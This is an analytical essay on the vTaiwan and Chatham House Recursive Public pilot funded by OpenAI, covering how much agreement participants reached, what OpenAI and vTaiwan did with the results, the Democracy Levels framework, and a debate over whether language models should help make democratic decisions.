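Devine and colleagues conclude that the public largely agrees on broad questions about AI governance, but that this consensus "may break down" over narrower decisions. They see the same pattern in work by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic on public input into the rules for a language model. The pilot's totals seem to support this conclusion. On the broad question, participants reached firm consensus on 79% of statements. On the narrower one, the figure was 57% in Taiwan and about 4% in the youth cohort.

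But Taiwan and the youth cohort had the same question, so its narrowness cannot explain the gap of 53 percentage points between them, which is more than twice the gap between Taiwan and the international cohort (22 points). The two cohorts had different people and different statements. vTaiwan's volunteers had spent weeks preparing their statements, many of which were about privacy and data, on which people can agree without deciding whether AI should vary by country. OpenAI's wording allowed such statements because it combined a question about principles with one about local variation. The programme for Lin's talk, mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), lists them as separate questions. If one cohort wrote mostly about principles and the other mostly about variation, their levels of agreement would differ even if their opinions were the same.

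The number of votes per statement also affects how much agreement appears. The international cohort spread its votes over 389 statements, while three of the four quoted youth statements received at least 250 votes each. A statement with only a few votes can reach 70% by chance, which is almost impossible with 250. Such chance results would make participants seem to agree more on the broad question than they did, although chance could hardly account for 171 statements at 90%.

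The results within Taiwan's cohort are better evidence for the team's conclusion, because the people and the question stayed the same. The most popular statements were general ones about openness and privacy, while the most divisive was about a particular comedian's request. But some broad subjects, such as whether to pursue superintelligence, also divided people, and some narrow ones, such as whether ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries, did not. It may matter more whether a statement makes people choose between two things they value. Voters could support transparency without giving anything up, but the comedian's joke made them weigh free expression against protection from prejudice.

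## What did OpenAI and vTaiwan do with the results?

OpenAI received the results and mentioned the project in its review of the grants, but it had never agreed to act on the results. The pilot had more effect in Taiwan because it brought volunteers back to vTaiwan and introduced them to organisations that wanted to work on rules for AI.

### A consultation without a responder

vTaiwan's process normally includes a responder, a body that answers what participants have proposed. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, add that whoever starts a discussion signs up to its result by a set date. In the Uber case the transport ministry had to respond, but in the pilot nobody did. Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui told the Taipei meeting that vTaiwan was still working out whether OpenAI or another AI developer should take this role in future. Devine and colleagues name the lack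 of a "robust decision-making end point" as one of the main ways in which the pilot departed from vTaiwan's usual practice.

Before the discussion began, Cui also raised the suspicion that OpenAI was paying for the exercise to improve its image. Cui called this "open washing", after greenwashing, in which a company makes a show of caring about the environment. According to vTaiwan's transcript, Cui acknowledged that people made this criticism and replied that the team was trying to involve OpenAI, which had not accepted an invitation to Taipei but had joined a roundtable in Britain. Cui added that the team was publishing its records so that researchers could study the process.

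The second reply is partly convincing. Because vTaiwan published the transcript, anyone can compare what people said in Taipei with the analysts' summary. But vTaiwan could publish only its own discussions, and the charge was about what OpenAI would do afterwards. Cui told participants that OpenAI's developers, public relations staff and managers would be able to read their views in the team's report, and that team members would visit the company's headquarters the following week. This gave participants a way to reach OpenAI, but no assurance that the company would respond.

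### What the team promised and what it delivered

vTaiwan and Chatham House promised five outputs in their application. They also planned to present their findings to leaders at Britain's AI summit, held on 1–2 November 2023.

| Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|
| A working recursive public linking the community, experts and decision-makers | Three cohorts deliberated, but no decision-maker had to respond |
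| A declaration of values made by participants | The final report contains popular statements and summaries, but no declaration |
| A 5,000-word report on the deliberations | The team completed *Recursive Public* in November 2023 |
| A 4,000-word "provocation paper" on using AI in democratic institutions | The final report discusses further uses of AI briefly and mentions no separate paper |
| A public livestreamed event in the last quarter of 2023 | Flynn Devine spoke at another organisation's webinar |

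The declaration would have been the participants' own statement to AI companies and governments. OpenAI instead received a report in which analysts and language models selected and described the participants' views. Devine and colleagues suggest that the popular statements could go into an "AI constitutional output", but they did not draft one.

Devine and colleagues do not mention the summit in their report. Maria Luciano attended Devine's webinar and wrote about it within a week of the summit, in *Collective intelligence and AI governance* (2023). Luciano reports that Devine argued public participation has to keep pace with the technology for its results to stay relevant. The Democracy Network, whose newsletter had helped to recruit participants, hosted the webinar, so it probably reached people who already favoured public participation.

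Chatham House published its collection of essays on AI governance in June 2024. According to Krasodomski and colleagues, it had asked its network of experts for their big questions about AI, and the essays offer some answers. The essays are mostly about how to govern AI, whereas the provocation paper was to be about what AI could do for democratic institutions.

### OpenAI's review and its later work

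OpenAI mentioned the Recursive Public twice in its January 2024 review. It grouped the project with two others whose processes were designed to find proposals with strong support across polarised groups. The result it cited was from one of the others, Collective Dialogues, whose policy guidelines each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. OpenAI gave no such figure for the Recursive Public, and the agenda-setting round could hardly have produced one because its voters did not form distinct camps.

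The other mention includes a finding missing from the team's own report. OpenAI wrote that the Recursive Public and another team, Deliberation at Scale, had found interest in using AI to improve democratic processes, and caution about how much power institutions should give to AI systems and their developers. It attributed this to work with a municipal government and to roundtables, but didn't say which team did which. The roundtables were probably Chatham House's.

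Other grantees' results supported the idea behind recursion. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, which is a reason to consult people more than once. In Collective Dialogues, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise. The review also noted that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, a concern for the pilot because it had recruited largely online.

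OpenAI announced in the same review that it was forming a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and incorporating it into the models, and would run trials with the grantees' prototypes. In a talk that April, recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said it was incorporating several of the prototypes into OpenAI's development and deployment work. Lee described five of the ten projects, but not the Recursive Public.

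A month later, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company called the draft a complement to its collective alignment work. Public input could now change a specific text, which the 2023 grantees had lacked.

OpenAI tried this in *Collective alignment* (August 2025), a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted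 some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

This study came closer to a decision than the pilot had, but it involved less deliberation because participants ranked answers individually, without discussing them. They did not read the whole Model Spec or vote on the proposed changes, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted what they wanted.

OpenAI's account of the study does not mention the 2023 grants or the Recursive Public. But Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI co-wrote the January 2024 review and was one of the study's four core contributors, so the grant programme probably helped to start this line of work. The pilot's influence is harder to see, because ranking a model's answers has little in common with voting on other people's statements in Polis.

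The study also didn't settle whether answers should vary between places, the question that the pilot had taken from OpenAI's list. OpenAI updated a single set of default behaviours and wrote that future work could define several, reflecting different values. Two years after the youth and Taiwan cohorts discussed the question, the company still treated it as a matter for research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

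Anthropic went further in using public input. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles. Anthropic edited the principles lightly and used them to train a research model. It later used one of them in training a model it released.

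### How much power did the pilot carry?

Ovadya and colleagues, including Flynn Devine, propose the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power an organisation hands over to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | How decisions happen |
|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation decides alone |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the organisation, which sets the question and interprets the answer |
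| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The decision is binding, as long as it is feasible |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when certain conditions arise |
| L5 | The democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. By the same standard, the Recursive Public was at L1 at most. OpenAI supplied the deep-dive question, chose when to start the process, and remained free to interpret or ignore the result. The pilot may not have reached even L1, which requires the results to inform the organisation, because OpenAI has not linked any decision about its models to the pilot's findings.

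vTaiwan's consultation on Uber would also count as L1, since the government had no duty to adopt what participants agreed on. Yet the two cases were very different for the people taking part. The transport ministry had to respond to the results, so participants could see what it accepted and hold it to account for the rest. The levels measure who has the power to decide, and a duty to answer does not change that. Ovadya and colleagues cover accountability separately, in a list of qualities that a democratic system needs in order to work well.

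The same list includes representation and informed participants, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a poorly made decision can be worse than leaving it free. That warning applies to the pilot. More than half of its international cohort lived in the UK and about two-thirds were male, so a binding vote would have given this group a say over a product used around the world. Many of the pilot's popular statements were also too general to put into effect.

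Devine and colleagues proposed a more modest next step, in which a few communities would deliberate on "a single concrete decision made by industry" and have limited power over it. The process would reach L2 if the company agreed in advance to do what the communities decided unless it had a specified kind of reason to refuse. Recursion alone would not reach L2, because a company can hold a series of consultations, each drawing on the last, and still be free to ignore them all.

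### What continued in Taiwan

Lin and colleagues' list of vTaiwan's topics has no entries between a consultation on open parliament in 2020 and the OpenAI project in 2023. Its two entries for 2024 are a guideline on generative AI and the AI Basic Law, a proposed general law on AI. Lin and colleagues presented the list in December 2023, so these two were plans or had barely begun. They show that vTaiwan meant to return to national regulation, but they are not evidence that it influenced the law.

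Some of the new work came from people who had attended the Taipei meeting. A representative of the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese campaign group, had joined by video. In November 2023 the foundation told Cui that the Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that runs Taiwan's courts, was preparing guidelines on how its own bodies should use generative AI. Cui and the foundation provisionally planned for vTaiwan to collect opinions and hold a deliberation in January, according to messages in g0v's chat archive (2023). Cui also discussed further work with the AI ethics researcher who had spoken in Taipei and worked at a think tank under Taiwan's science council.

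These contacts may have been more useful to vTaiwan than anything OpenAI did with the report. The Judicial Yuan had guidelines to write, so it could have been the responder that the pilot lacked. But the messages describe only plans, and vTaiwan remained a small group without direct government backing.

The pilot's published map of ideas had left out Taiwan. In early November, one of the volunteers filled this gap by using Talk to the City to analyse the Taipei transcript together with the Polis comments. The volunteers also kept in touch with OpenAI. Cui suggested a meeting after hearing that Lee would be in Taiwan that December. The next day, another member shared an article arguing that OpenAI's approach to alignment might conflict with the purpose of democracy. Cui replied that the group, which had taken OpenAI's money, had been wondering about the same thing.

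vTaiwan later gave language models a larger part in its process. Its members describe this in vTaiwan's *AI 用於數位公民參與經驗共筆*, a set of shared notes on using AI in public participation. Joshua Yang wrote that models examine the statements each Polis group supports or rejects, and try to work out the values and assumptions behind them. During face-to-face meetings, models follow the conversation and look for signs that people have begun to understand one another or to agree. Participants then vote on whether the summaries are accurate.

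The vote improves on the pilot, in which the analysts sent summaries back to participants but reported no vote on them. It would help most with misrepresented opinions, since people can tell whether a summary describes what they think. It would be less likely to catch mistakes like those in Claude's table of votes, because no participant knows the totals. Someone would have to check those figures against the data. Another member, Tim, described a similar check for meetings, in which people correct an AI-produced transcript before AI summarises it. Cui, who had hosted such discussions, thought they still needed a human facilitator to draw people out and offer a relevant example at the right moment.

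### Should language models help to make democratic decisions?

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss the Recursive Public among several projects that use language models in deliberation. They mention the charge of "democracy-washing" but set it aside to judge the projects on their merits. They mistakenly write that the deep dive took up one of the priorities from the agenda-setting round. The team had designed the process that way but did not choose the question that way.

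Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. Democracy has to let people with conflicting interests live together, and the losing side needs a reason to accept the result. A majority vote provides one because anyone can understand the rule and check the count. If a decision rests on a summary or compromise written by a language model, the losers cannot inspect how the model produced it, and they may reasonably suspect bias or manipulation.

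They also warn that models' summaries can invent details, subtly change what people meant, and miss a rare but important point, such as a small group's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. People make such mistakes too, but they can be held to account, and their different biases may partly cancel out. One model used everywhere would repeat the same bias. Their evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 models, and they expect that better training and testing could fix many of these faults. Their objection about losers would still apply if the summaries were accurate, because people who cannot check a correct summary may not be persuaded by it.

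The pilot partly supports them. A participant on the losing side of the youth cohort's debate could have rejected Claude's summary by pointing out that its vote totals were impossible. But the team's 75% rule for the map of ideas hid minority views even though it was simple, public and involved no language model. A transparent procedure makes such a fault easier to find but does not prevent it.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that these experiments reveal much about real politics, because participants discussed questions that mostly did not affect them directly, with little at stake and nobody pressuring them. They argue that almost any method would look good under those conditions, including ordinary representative democracy. Their criticism fits the international cohort better than the Taipei meeting, where people from immigrant, Indigenous, and gay and lesbian organisations discussed how AI might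 treat their own communities.

Lazar and Manuali are more favourable to using language models in informal public discussion, where people learn about issues and form opinions before anyone makes a decision. Models could translate, explain complicated material, or help people find useful information online. They cite the Recursive Public as a forum that could help citizens discover what others believe and reconsider their own views, provided it is not presented as a way to settle disagreements.

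The pilot met that condition because it had no decision to make. Devine and colleagues saw this as a weakness and wanted later rounds to have some power, but Lazar and Manuali's objection would then apply. A follow-up could satisfy both pairs of concerns by using language models to help participants understand the arguments, then letting the participants decide by a vote that anyone can count.
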